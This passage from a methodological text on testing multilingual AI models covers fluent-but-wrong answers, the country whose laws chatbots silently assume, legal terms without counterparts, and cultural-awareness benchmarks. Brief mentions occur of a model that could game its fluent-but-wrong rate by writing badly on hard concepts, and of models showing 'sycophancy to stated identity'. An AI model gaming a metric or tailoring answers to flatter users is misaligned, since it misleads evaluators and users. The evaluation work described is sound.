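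Some training data improves a model's fluency without fixing its concepts. In *MELLA*, Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe images in eight languages. Descriptions translated from English made the models more fluent but did little to help them recognise local people and objects, which required captions written by people on local websites. In one example, a model with better Arabic described a man in traditional dress in detail, but only a model trained on local captions could identify him as a Saudi prince. A developer who adds only translated text could therefore get more answers that are fluent but wrong.

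### Calculating the fluent-but-wrong rate

Suppose the developer tests 40 risky concepts in Moroccan Arabic with five prompts each, which gives 200 outputs. These results are invented.

| | Right concept | Wrong concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Not fluent | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

Of the 200 outputs, 180 are fluent, a fluency score of 90 percent. Of those 180, 54 are wrong, a fluent-but-wrong rate of 30 percent. The other 126, or 63 percent of all outputs, are both fluent and right. If the developer published only the fluency score, readers would have no sign of the 54 errors. Averaging fluency with adequacy (67 percent) would give 78.5 percent, which also hides them.

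Developers should report the fluent-but-wrong rate separately because readers are more likely to be careful with clumsy text. Suppose a second model writes only 120 fluent outputs, 12 of them with a wrong concept. Its fluency is 60 percent, its fluent-but-wrong rate is 10 percent, and 54 percent of its outputs are both fluent and right. A translator who checks every line might prefer the first model, which leaves less to rewrite. For patients who can't check the answers, the second could be safer, because it gives 12 convincing wrong answers instead of 54. The developer should publish all three figures, since a model could lower its fluent-but-wrong rate just by writing badly about the hardest concepts.

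The usual formula gives a margin of error of 6.7 points on the 30 percent, which is too small because the five outputs for one concept are not independent. A model that confuses tanjia with tagine may make the same mistake in all five. If the outputs for each concept always succeeded or failed together, the 180 fluent outputs would be equivalent to only about 36 independent results, and the margin would be 15 points. Adding concepts therefore improves the estimate more than adding prompts for the same ones.

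The 30 percent also applies only to concepts the developer chose because they were risky. If such concepts come up in 5 percent of real conversations, and the model handles them about as well as in the test, about 1.5 percent of its fluent answers would contain one of these errors. The developer can check the 5 percent by having speakers read a random sample of conversations.

In the earlier example, the developer listed Moroccan chat in Arabic letters as supported because the model passed the test of answering questions about a text. The developer can keep that listing for that task, but for open conversation about food, family or household matters, it should list the cell as tested, with the 30 percent figure beside it.

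## Testing answers about a country's laws and public services

The language of a question is a poor guide to which country's rules the answer should follow. People who share a language can live under different rules, as in the earlier example of income tax in Mexico and Spain. One legal system can also work in several languages. *One Law, Many Languages* (Ho and Niklaus, 2023) presents a benchmark covering five languages, drawn from Swiss law alone. People also move between countries, so an Egyptian in Lyon may ask in Arabic about French housing benefit, and a Chinese student in Toronto may ask in Chinese about Canadian tax.

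An answer about a country's laws or public services can be wrong in two ways. A wrong-country error applies the laws, agencies or procedures of a country the user didn't mean. For example, accountants reported in 2026 that they were correcting AI tax advice that applied US rules to Canadians. A wrong-rule error misstates the rules of the right country, for instance by giving a deadline that no longer applies. A developer should count the two separately because they need different remedies. Asking users where they live can prevent wrong-country errors, but it won't correct a model's mistakes about the local rules.

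### Which country models assume

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models respond when a prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as taxes, pensions and labour rights, and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. A typical prompt is "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Chinese.

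The team gave the prompts to four models from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). They varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, in three ways. The first added no instruction, the second asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and the third demanded a single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model wrote each response, labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose framework each one mainly used. The table combines the results for the seven models.

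| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
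| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Forcing a single answer tripled the share of English-language answers that described the US, from 23.6 to 74.5 percent, but barely changed the share of Chinese-language answers that described China. About half the Chinese-language answers describe China even without any instruction. In English, the default to the US appears mostly when a single answer is forced, and an ordinary answer is more likely to compare countries or stay general.

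All seven models leaned the same way under all three system prompts. The developer's home country doesn't explain this, since the Chinese-developed models, when forced, used a US framework for 81.1 percent of the English prompts. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With no system prompt, the US-developed models used a Chinese framework 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English, but the 95 percent interval runs from 17 to 65 points. Wang and Suresh suggest that this happens because English text about taxes or unions is mostly about the US and Chinese text is mostly about China, but their audit can't test this.

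To check the labels, a second bilingual coder labelled 150 of the responses and chose the same label for 125 (a kappa of 0.78). Disagreement on one response in six is too little to explain a difference between 51.0 and 3.6 percent.

The audit covers only two languages, and its prompts are noun phrases, whereas real users often give clues to their country, such as a currency or a city. Some of the Chinese prompts may also contain clues. They are in simplified characters, which Taiwan doesn't use, and one includes 行政复议, the name of an appeal procedure in mainland law that Taiwan calls 訴願. The labels don't record whether a response told the user which country it assumed. A response that opens with "In the United States" counts the same as one that gives US rules without naming the country, so the 74.5 percent figure doesn't measure how many answers were misleading.

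Rates are lower for questions that people have actually asked chatbots. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected such questions in English and had three 2026 models answer them. A model judge found an unjustified US perspective in 9.1 percent of the answers, and in 13.1 percent when the models could search the web. Many of the questions concern subjects such as nutrition or relationships, where the country often matters little, so the rate for tax or employment questions alone could be much higher.

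### Whether the main country is a good enough guess

A model that silently assumes users mean a language's main country will mislead some of them, even if, as a developer might argue, this default serves most users well and saves everyone a question. If 80 percent of users mean that country, the default misleads the other 20 percent.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Suppose users take 15 seconds to answer "Which country are you in?" and 3 seconds to read "This applies to Egypt" at the top of an answer. Suppose also that, of the 200 users who meant another country, 180 notice the statement and spend 15 seconds correcting it, while 20 overlook it.

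| What the chatbot does | Extra time for 1,000 users | Users misled |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the main country silently | None | 200 |
| States the country it assumes | 95 minutes | 20 |
| Asks before answering | 250 minutes | 0 |

Stating the country is better than leaving it out if a misleading answer wastes more than about 32 seconds of a user's time (95 minutes divided by the 180 users it keeps from being misled). Asking the user which country they mean is better still if the time lost exceeds about 8 minutes (the extra 155 minutes divided by the 20 more users it helps). Nearly any mistake about taxes or benefits wastes more than 32 seconds, so leaving out the country is hard to defend. Missing an appeal deadline is far worse than losing 8 minutes, so the chatbot should ask when a question involves one.

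These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If 95 percent of users meant the main country, naming that country in the answer would still save time on average, as long as a mistake wasted more than about 80 seconds. For a language such as Spanish, which is official in some 20 countries, the main country's share would be far below 80 percent and the case for a default much weaker. A default also harms some users more than others, because a migrant who asks about local rules in her first language gets the wrong country's rules every time.

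Wang and Suresh likewise recommend asking for the location or stating the scope at the start of the answer. They warn that constant questions can burden newcomers, so a chatbot shouldn't ask when the conversation already makes the country clear.

### Legal terms without a counterpart

Even when a model identifies the right country, the language it is answering in may have no exact word for that country's institution. In a common-law trust, one person legally owns property but must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary, who has rights in the property itself. German law has no identical institution. The nearest, the *Treuhand*, relies mainly on a contract between the parties, so calling a trust a *Treuhand* without explaining the difference could mislead a German reader about what happens if the manager goes bankrupt.

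Legal translators have several ways to handle such a term:

- keep the original word and explain it, as in "a trust, an arrangement under which...";
- use the nearest local institution and say how it differs;
- describe what the institution does, without naming a local equivalent.

The right choice depends on the reader. Someone filling in a British form needs the word "trust" because the form uses it, while someone who only wants to know who controls a grandmother's house may find a description more useful. A test should therefore accept any of the three, and mark an answer wrong only if it treats the two institutions as the same. Administrative terms need the same care, since a "residence permit" or a "civil partnership" can carry different rights in each country.

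Missing counterparts also make it hard to compare a model's knowledge of two countries. Comparative lawyers get around this by starting from a practical problem and comparing how each legal system solves it, a method called functionalism. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CrossLex* to match 55 legal issues across China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

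### How well models know each country's rules

An answer based on the wrong legal rule can look like common sense. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Taiwanese law. In one exam question, a widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. The models had to work out how much the first son inherits. Eleven answered NT$1.5 million, an equal split of the cash, and the other two answered NT$0.75 million. The right answer is NT$2.25 million, because Taiwan's Civil Code adds gifts for starting a business back into the estate, but not gifts for study. The estate therefore counts as NT$4.5 million, and each son's share is half of that.

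Questions like this have to come from the country concerned, since a translated test keeps its foreign content. The broadest collection is by Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, who gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 examinations in 52 countries and 44 languages. The examinations range from school subjects to medical and driving licences. The team divided them by how much they depend on the region:

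| Kind of question | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | 34.4% | Mathematics, physics |
| Explicitly regional | 18.8% | Local law, clinical guidelines, licensing rules |
| Cultural | 16.4% | National history, social norms |
| Implicitly regional | 30.4% | Business practice |

GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored about 77 percent on a sample of these questions but 68.6 percent on professional certification exams. In Greek, it scored 71.3 percent overall and 54.1 percent on medical licence questions. In every language with both kinds of history exam except Telugu, it did better on world history than on the region's own. Comparing history exams is fairer than comparing all general questions with all regional ones, because the general questions include a lot of mathematics, which GPT-4o did poorly on.

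Romanou and colleagues labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so some "regional" questions need no local knowledge. More importantly for multilingual users, INCLUDE asks about each region in a language used there, so a low score in Greek could come from weak Greek or from poor knowledge of Greek institutions. The test also can't show how the model would answer a Greek speaker living in Germany. Telling the models which region a question came from made little difference, probably because the language already indicated the region.

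Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, separated the effects of language and country by asking three freely available models about Saudi Arabia's data protection law and the European Union's GDPR, in both Arabic and English. The models had to say which article covers a given matter. They were right 94 to 100 percent of the time on the GDPR, but only 7 to 40 percent on the Saudi law. The language of the question made no consistent difference, as GPT-OSS-120B did better in Arabic and the other two did better in English. Someone who tested Saudi law only in Arabic might have attributed the errors to the models' weak Arabic.

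Some of Alrajeh's questions had no correct article to cite. When asked which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that appears only in separate regulations, the models invented an answer in 6 of 9 cases. Two of four responses described the content of an article that Saudi Arabia had repealed. The models stated confidence of 80 percent or more for 91 percent of their false citations, so a product can't use stated confidence to filter them out. The study is small because usage limits allowed only 372 of 720 planned responses. Citing article numbers is also a harsh test, since a model may know a rule without knowing its number.

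A model's knowledge can vary between places even when everyone asks in English. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 requests for legal advice on Reddit into short scenarios with no local terms. They asked three models from late 2024 to summarise a relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers found errors in 45 percent of the responses for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney, and serious errors in 24, 37 and 46 percent. Australian states make much of the country's tenancy law, and every summary of the New South Wales tenancy act contained an error, compared with 39 percent of summaries of the national employment act.

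Newer models do much better on some tests. In *CrossLex*, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion for a named country 99.6 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 98.3 percent of the time. But Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models had agreed, which removed many of the hardest. When the models had to match several conclusions to their countries, GPT-5.6 fell to 43.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 to 86.9 percent. GPT-5.6's low score is odd because its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had helped select the questions, so the instructions or answer format may explain part of the fall.

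To test longer answers about public services, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, generated 22,066 questions and answers from the British government's website. They scored models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched the claims in the expected answer and covered its facts. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. When given no examples, the models declined to answer at most 1.4 percent of the time, so users get little warning of a poor answer. Another language model wrote the reference answers, which go out of date whenever the government changes a rule.

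### Crossing language with country

To find both kinds of error, a developer can vary the language and the country independently. Suppose the developer of the Arabic chatbot learns that many of its users live in France. It could test two languages and two countries in six combinations:

| Country in the question | Asked in Arabic | Asked in French |
|---|---|---|
| Named, and usual for the language | Egypt | France |
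| Named, but mismatched | France | Egypt |
| Omitted | None | None |

The test takes five steps:

1. Choose practical problems that arise in both countries, such as "My employer dismissed me without notice. What am I owed?"
2. Have a professional in each country write the correct answer, with its official source, the date, and any differences between regions.
3. Have speakers write each question in both languages. The versions without a country should have no currencies, agency names or other clues.
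4. Label the country each answer uses and whether the answer states it. If the question names a country and the answer uses that one, check the rule as well.
5. Add a few questions about repealed rules, or rules that never existed, to see whether the model admits that there is no answer.

When a question omits the country, the model passes if it asks which country the user means, compares several countries or states its assumption. It fails if it assumes a country without saying so. A general answer needs its own label because it doesn't mislead the user but may not help.

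For medical questions, testers need to decide at the second step whether the answer should vary at all. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US. The anthropologists consistently favoured adapting answers to cultural context, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates medical questions with one universal answer from those whose answer depends on context.

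Official guidelines can settle which answer is correct in many cases. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws on guidelines from separate bodies in Japan, Germany, Australia and individual Canadian provinces. If two countries' guidelines differ on a treatment, the test needs a correct answer for each country. If the guidelines agree, a difference between the model's answers may indicate an error.

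### Reporting results by institution

The following results are invented. The developer asked 50 questions about each institution in each column. For questions that named a country, the table lists wrong-country errors first and wrong-rule errors second.

| Institution | Arabic, Egypt named | Arabic, France named | French, France named | Arabic, no country: silent default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 0 and 14 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 5 | 31 |
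| Dismissal from a job | 0 and 12 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 4 | 28 |
| Renting a home | 1 and 19 | 12 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 0 and 15 | 2 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 12 |
| Total of 200 | 1 and 60 | 22 and 22 | 0 and 20 | 106 |

If the developer published only accuracy, readers would see 70 percent for Arabic questions about Egypt and 78 percent for Arabic questions about France, but not that the errors differ in kind. The model nearly always has the right country when asked about Egypt but often gets the rule wrong, so it needs better Egyptian sources. It makes about as many wrong-rule errors about France in Arabic as in French, which suggests that it can use its knowledge of French law in both languages. But in 22 cases it ignored the country the user named, most often in questions about renting. More French legal text is unlikely to fix that, but instructing the model to start each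 answer by repeating the named country might.

To address the 106 silent defaults, the developer should change how the chatbot handles missing information, which does not require retraining the model, and then test it again. The test had only 50 questions per institution, so the rate of wrong-country answers about renting (12 of 50) has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The developer should write more questions about renting before relying on the exact rate.

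The published table should also give the date of the answer key. Tax thresholds and benefit rates often change every year, so last year's score on Egyptian income tax may not show how well the model answers today. The developer can include the date in its claim, for example "answers questions in Arabic about Egyptian employment law as of June 2026", and if the law changes, withdraw the claim until it has repeated the test.

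## Testing a claim of cultural awareness

Questions about manners, family life or beliefs often have no official answer, unlike most questions about tax or tenancy, and neighbours may answer them differently. A developer who calls a model culturally aware therefore has to say which of the label's four meanings it intends and test each one separately. Suppose the developer of the Arabic chatbot wants to make the claim for Egypt.

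| Part of the claim | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts and practices | What do people commonly eat for breakfast? | An answer that Egyptians also give |
| Judging norms | A guest finishes everything on the plate. Is that polite? | The judgement most Egyptians would make, or a fair account of how they disagree |
| Resembling surveyed values | How important is religion in life? | Answers in about the same proportions as those of Egyptians in a survey |
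| Adapting to a user | Help me tell my aunt that I can't come to dinner | A message that suits this user and this aunt |

Success on one part of cultural awareness is weak evidence of success on the others. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* that a model may endorse deference to superiors on a questionnaire and still write a blunt e-mail to a manager.

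### Facts and everyday practices

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests cultural knowledge with questions such as what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). People from 45 countries and regions proposed questions from their own experience, and an AI tool put them into multiple-choice form. Five people from the relevant region then answered each question, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696.

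Question format greatly affected the scores. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, got 89.6 percent right when it chose from four options, close to the 92.4 percent that people scored. When it had to judge each option separately as true or false, and get all four right, it scored 61.4 percent. Much of that drop comes from requiring all four judgements to be correct. A model that makes 88.5 percent of the individual judgements correctly would get all four right only about 61 percent of the time, if its mistakes were independent. But the multiple-choice version is too generous, because a program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40.4 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

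Models also tended to pick only one answer when several were right, such as chopsticks and spoons for the utensils people use in China. On the true-or-false version, models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one right answer and 20.9 percent on the 142 questions with more than one.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asks 500 short-answer questions, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each of 16 countries and regions answered each question, and a model's answer counts as right if any of the five gave it. The 16 models tested averaged 79.2 percent on questions about the United States in English and 12.2 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

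Part of that gap is due to language, since models answered questions about cultures with low-resource languages better in English than in the local language. Comparing two countries that share a language is more informative. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, with all questions in Korean. However, the team found very few North Koreans to write answers and had to relax its rule on how long they had lived in the country.

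Other tests cover only facts that anyone can look up. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know about nine countries: China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions, in seven languages, cover the years when leaders were born and wars began, and the locations of national parks and World Heritage sites. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 72 percent. Models often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in its own main language, but the questions were machine-translated, so translation errors could explain some of the difference.

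Most citizens could not give the birth years of their past leaders, yet Tanwar and colleagues count such facts as "cultural literacy". GPT-4 averaged 90 percent on the locations of World Heritage sites and 55 percent on leaders' birth years. A difference that large suggests that the overall score depends heavily on which facts the researchers chose. A high score would show good recall of encyclopaedia entries, but it would be little evidence that the model knows everyday things such as what people eat for breakfast.

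### Judging norms

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries, which GPT-4 Turbo generated from rules of etiquette in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. The model being tested judges whether the behavior in each story is acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral. In one story set in Egypt, a dinner guest empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The expected answer is no, because leaving a little food shows appreciation there. The prompt gives either the rule itself, the country with a general value such as respect for the host, or only the country.

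*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the answer "neutral" means the rule paired with a story has nothing to do with it. A reader would probably take it to mean that opinions differ or that nobody would mind. In one story, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The paired rule is about dressing neatly, so the right answer is "neutral". A model given only the country has no information that a rule about clothes was involved. Even the country is incidental, since the prompt names Peru but the story was written for Austria.

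Seven models identified 47 percent of the neutral stories when they saw the rule, 14 percent when they saw the country and a value, and 5 percent when they saw only the country. These misses badly distort the overall score and can make a model's knowledge of etiquette look poor. With only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed all 797 neutral stories and scored 65 percent overall, although its results on the other 1,818 stories work out at 94 percent. The test can still expose real weaknesses. For example, a small Gemma 4 model recognised only 42.5 percent of the stories in which someone broke a norm.

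When the rule was visible, explaining the neutral option in the prompt raised the share of neutral stories identified from 47 to 80 percent, but accuracy on the other stories fell from 92 to 79 percent. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend asking separately whether the norm applies and whether the action follows it, and reporting a score for each. Their audit covers a single benchmark, and nobody has measured how well people do when they see only the country.

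Some of the stories also need no cultural knowledge. In one story set in India, Alice offers a plate of food with her right hand. This would be acceptable almost anywhere, so a model that ignored the country would still get it right. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the same story in two countries where the correct answers differ, and giving credit only if the model gets both right.

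### Resembling surveyed values

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines questions from Pew Research and the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In a typical World Values Survey question, respondents rate how important family is in their life, choosing from four answers that range from "very important" to "not at all important". Researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in each country.

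The comparison depends heavily on how the questions are laid out. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of 2024 a set of 180 of these questions that had been answered by people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes don't affect the meaning, but they often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore seem closest to one country with one layout and to a different country with another. People's survey answers also depend on layout, and the study did not measure how much the same changes would shift them.

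Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. It may have chosen it only because it was the safe answer, so the result doesn't prove that the model is unbiased, but it does mean that the earlier finding can't be treated as a stable fact about the model.

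Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few values predict the rest. They grouped countries using six dimensions of culture, such as individualism, and then using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the six-dimension groups barely better than chance, both for people's answers and for the models'. A developer who finds that a model resembles Egyptians on individualism therefore can't assume that it resembles them on other dimensions.

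A model that gives middling answers for every country will also seem accurate for countries whose true scores are near the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for different countries, their results clustered near the middle, unlike the real survey data. A developer can check for this by comparing the model with a baseline that always gives the middle answer. The developer should also run every question in several layouts, chosen before seeing any results, and publish the range of scores.

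Even a reliable match may not be what users want. An Egyptian who asks for advice about a career or a marriage isn't necessarily asking for the average Egyptian's opinion.

### Adapting to a particular user

When an American asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m., a Japanese colleague may answer "It is possible" to signal doubt, but a literal translation would sound like a promise. Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace e-mails from American English into Japanese with three kinds of prompt. One only requested a translation, one said that the reader was a Japanese colleague, and one explained Japanese business manners. Fifty native speakers rated the tone, and Tenzer and colleagues concluded that prompts tailored to the culture can improve it. Having likely readers judge real messages is the most direct test of adaptation, although five e-mails are too few to support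 a general claim.

Adapting to a user also means recognizing when to set a custom aside. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models on scenarios in which a custom conflicts with what somebody wants. For example, a dinner guest in India is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. Mistral 7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, while Llama 3.1 8B often chose the preference. Either choice can be appropriate, but a model that follows a custom neither person wants is not adapting to them.

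The opposite failure is to treat users as typical of their country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that three models changed their advice mainly according to the country a user named, and called one model's behaviour "sycophancy to stated identity". To detect this, a developer can invent pairs of users from the same country who want different things. If the model gives the same wedding advice to an Egyptian who values privacy and an Egyptian who wants the whole family involved, it is responding to their country rather than to what each of them wants.

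### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most research on culture and language models uses a substitute for culture that is easier to record. *CultureMINE* (2026) found that 72.8 percent of the papers it surveyed used language to stand for culture and 22.2 percent used a country or region. A country is a good substitute for things that a government sets nationally, such as school holidays or the emergency telephone number, but a poor one for food, manners or family life.

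People in the same country often disagree about cultural questions. In BLEnD, an average of only 3.16 of the five local annotators gave the most popular answer to a question. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries to judge their scenarios, and found the least agreement when participants judged their own country. This may be because outsiders know only the general rule, while insiders also know the exceptions.

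A test can leave out minorities unintentionally. Chiu and colleagues noticed that questions about Welsh customs failed the four-out-of-five rule because annotators from elsewhere in the United Kingdom could not answer them, so the team sent those questions to people living in Wales. The recruitment platform allowed such detailed selection only in the United Kingdom and the United States, which meant that similar questions from minorities in other countries could not be rechecked this way.

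Recruitment rules also exclude most of the diaspora. CulturalBench chose annotators by nationality and where they had lived before 18, and BLEnD required them to have spent more than half their lives in the country. These rules are a sensible way to find people who know a place well, but they leave out a woman who grew up in Lyon with Egyptian parents. She may be more likely than someone in Cairo to ask a chatbot how to behave at a cousin's wedding there.

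The number and background of annotators limit what a score can mean. The platform used for CulturalBench had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh, and five of them represented the whole country. For NormAd, workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories from all 75 countries. They could confirm that a story matched the Cultural Atlas, but not that Egyptians, for example, would agree with a story about Egypt. The Atlas draws on interviews with community members, but a NormAd score still measures agreement with a guide written to inform Australians.

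Involving local people helps only if they can change the test. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 124 tests for stereotypes in languages other than English. For 65 of them (52 percent), the only sign of cultural awareness was that people from the culture had taken part, with no record of the problems they raised or how the developers dealt with them. The developers of another 14 paid no attention to culture, and those of the remaining 45 documented what they had considered. They might record, for example, that they replaced rugby with a sport people play locally, or added questions about caste.

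Counting the countries a test covers can hide how narrow its questions are. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Of its 4,326 questions, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. The audit traced them to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, the share about the Global South falls from 8.4 to 5.4 percent.

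Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. English was the language of 76.3 percent of the conversations and of an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. The sample comes from an early dataset, and it doesn't show where the voters live, because people anywhere can write in English. The audit's scores for cultural narrowness are less reliable than its counts, because two raters agreed less often than chance on two of the six criteria. SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena aren't presented as measures of cultural awareness, and the audit shows why a good result on either is no evidence of it.

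### How a majority becomes the right answer

Most tests need one correct answer to each question, so their makers have to choose one even when people disagree. In an invented example, 200 people in one country say whether a guest may refuse a second helping.

| Respondents | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City (120) | 84 (70%) | 36 (30%) | Acceptable |
| Countryside (80) | 26 (32.5%) | 54 (67.5%) | Not acceptable |
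| Everyone (200) | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) | Acceptable |

An answer key based on the majority gives full marks to an unqualified "acceptable", although 45 percent of the respondents disagree, including two thirds of those in the countryside. Warning the user that rural hosts may take offence would be better advice, but the key doesn't include that answer. The sample also doesn't establish that there is a majority, because the margin of error on 55 percent is 7 points.

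Requiring four out of five annotators to agree is safer, but five people are too few to detect a close split. If a population is divided 55 to 45 and five people chosen at random each pick one side, at least four of them will agree about 39 percent of the time. In a third of those cases, they will agree on the minority view. Some researchers keep only unanimous items. For instance, *CALM* (2026) reports results on posts where every annotator in a country agreed about whether the post was hate speech. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it restricts the test to cases that people in the country find easy.

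*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) suggests the more demanding standard of testing whether a model can explain the range of views within and between societies. A developer can apply it by sorting questions by whether respondents broadly agree, using far more than five respondents. For questions with broad agreement, it can report ordinary accuracy. For the rest, it can ask the model to estimate what share of people would find the action acceptable, and report the error. In the example, an estimate of 60 percent is off by 5 points and an estimate of 95 percent is off by 40, although an answer key based on the majority view would score them the same. Speakers should also check whether the model mentions the disagreement when a user asks for advice.

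Borah and colleagues found that current models could match the majority's choice but did poorly at reflecting how divided or uncertain people were, with a best correlation of 0.24 on that measure. Alongside the scores, the developer should publish how many people answered, where they live and grew up, which groups they belong to, and how each group answered.

### Consistency across languages and local answers

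Developers often train a model to give the same answer in every language, so that what it learned in English is also available in Greek. This helps with a question such as what percentage of the human body is water. But if the model also starts to give 911 as the emergency number in every language, it has become worse for most users.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. They tried four methods in six languages, including training on translated conversations and shifting the model's internal numbers towards those for English. All four raised the average Global MMLU score, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered the BLEnD score. The method with the largest BLEnD loss, 3.4 points, trains the model to carry its English abilities into other languages, and it gained 1.9 points on Global MMLU.

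Han and colleagues removed the country from the BLEnD questions and counted the answer for Spain as correct in Spanish and the answer for South Korea as correct in Korean. A model therefore scored well by guessing the country from the language, the same habit that gives Mexicans Spain's tax rules. Some of these losses may therefore reflect weaker guessing rather than lost knowledge, and repeating the test with the country named would show how much. The gains are also not purely in universal knowledge, because many Global MMLU questions depend on familiarity with the West.

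In the study, shared facts were easiest to influence in the model's middle layers and local answers in deeper ones. Adjusting the two sets of layers separately improved both scores, but some of the trade-off remained. A developer who reports a higher multilingual average after such training should therefore also report local-knowledge scores from before and after the training, tested with and without the country named.

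### Whether culture can be tested at all

Some researchers think these problems have a more fundamental cause than poor design. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that most treat culture as a fixed set of facts or opinions. Anthropologists see culture as something people do, dispute and change in particular situations. For example, a guest's refusal of food can be rude, modest or a joke, depending on who is at the table. If this criticism is right, a model could raise its score by learning stereotypes more thoroughly.

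Some failures, such as being unable to name a snack Ethiopian children eat, show a lack of cultural awareness under any theory of culture, and a simple test can detect them. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't want to abandon testing. They recommend using real stories and situations, involving communities in the design, and recording disagreement as part of the data.

Other researchers defend imperfect tests because the alternative is to rely on developers' impressions of their own products. Khan and colleagues, despite their results, say their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. But a misleading test can do more harm than no test. A developer who trusted Gemini's score of 65 percent on NormAd might spend months teaching etiquette to a model that already judged 94 percent of the answerable stories correctly. Training models to match majority answers may also teach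 them to hide disagreement that users need to know about.

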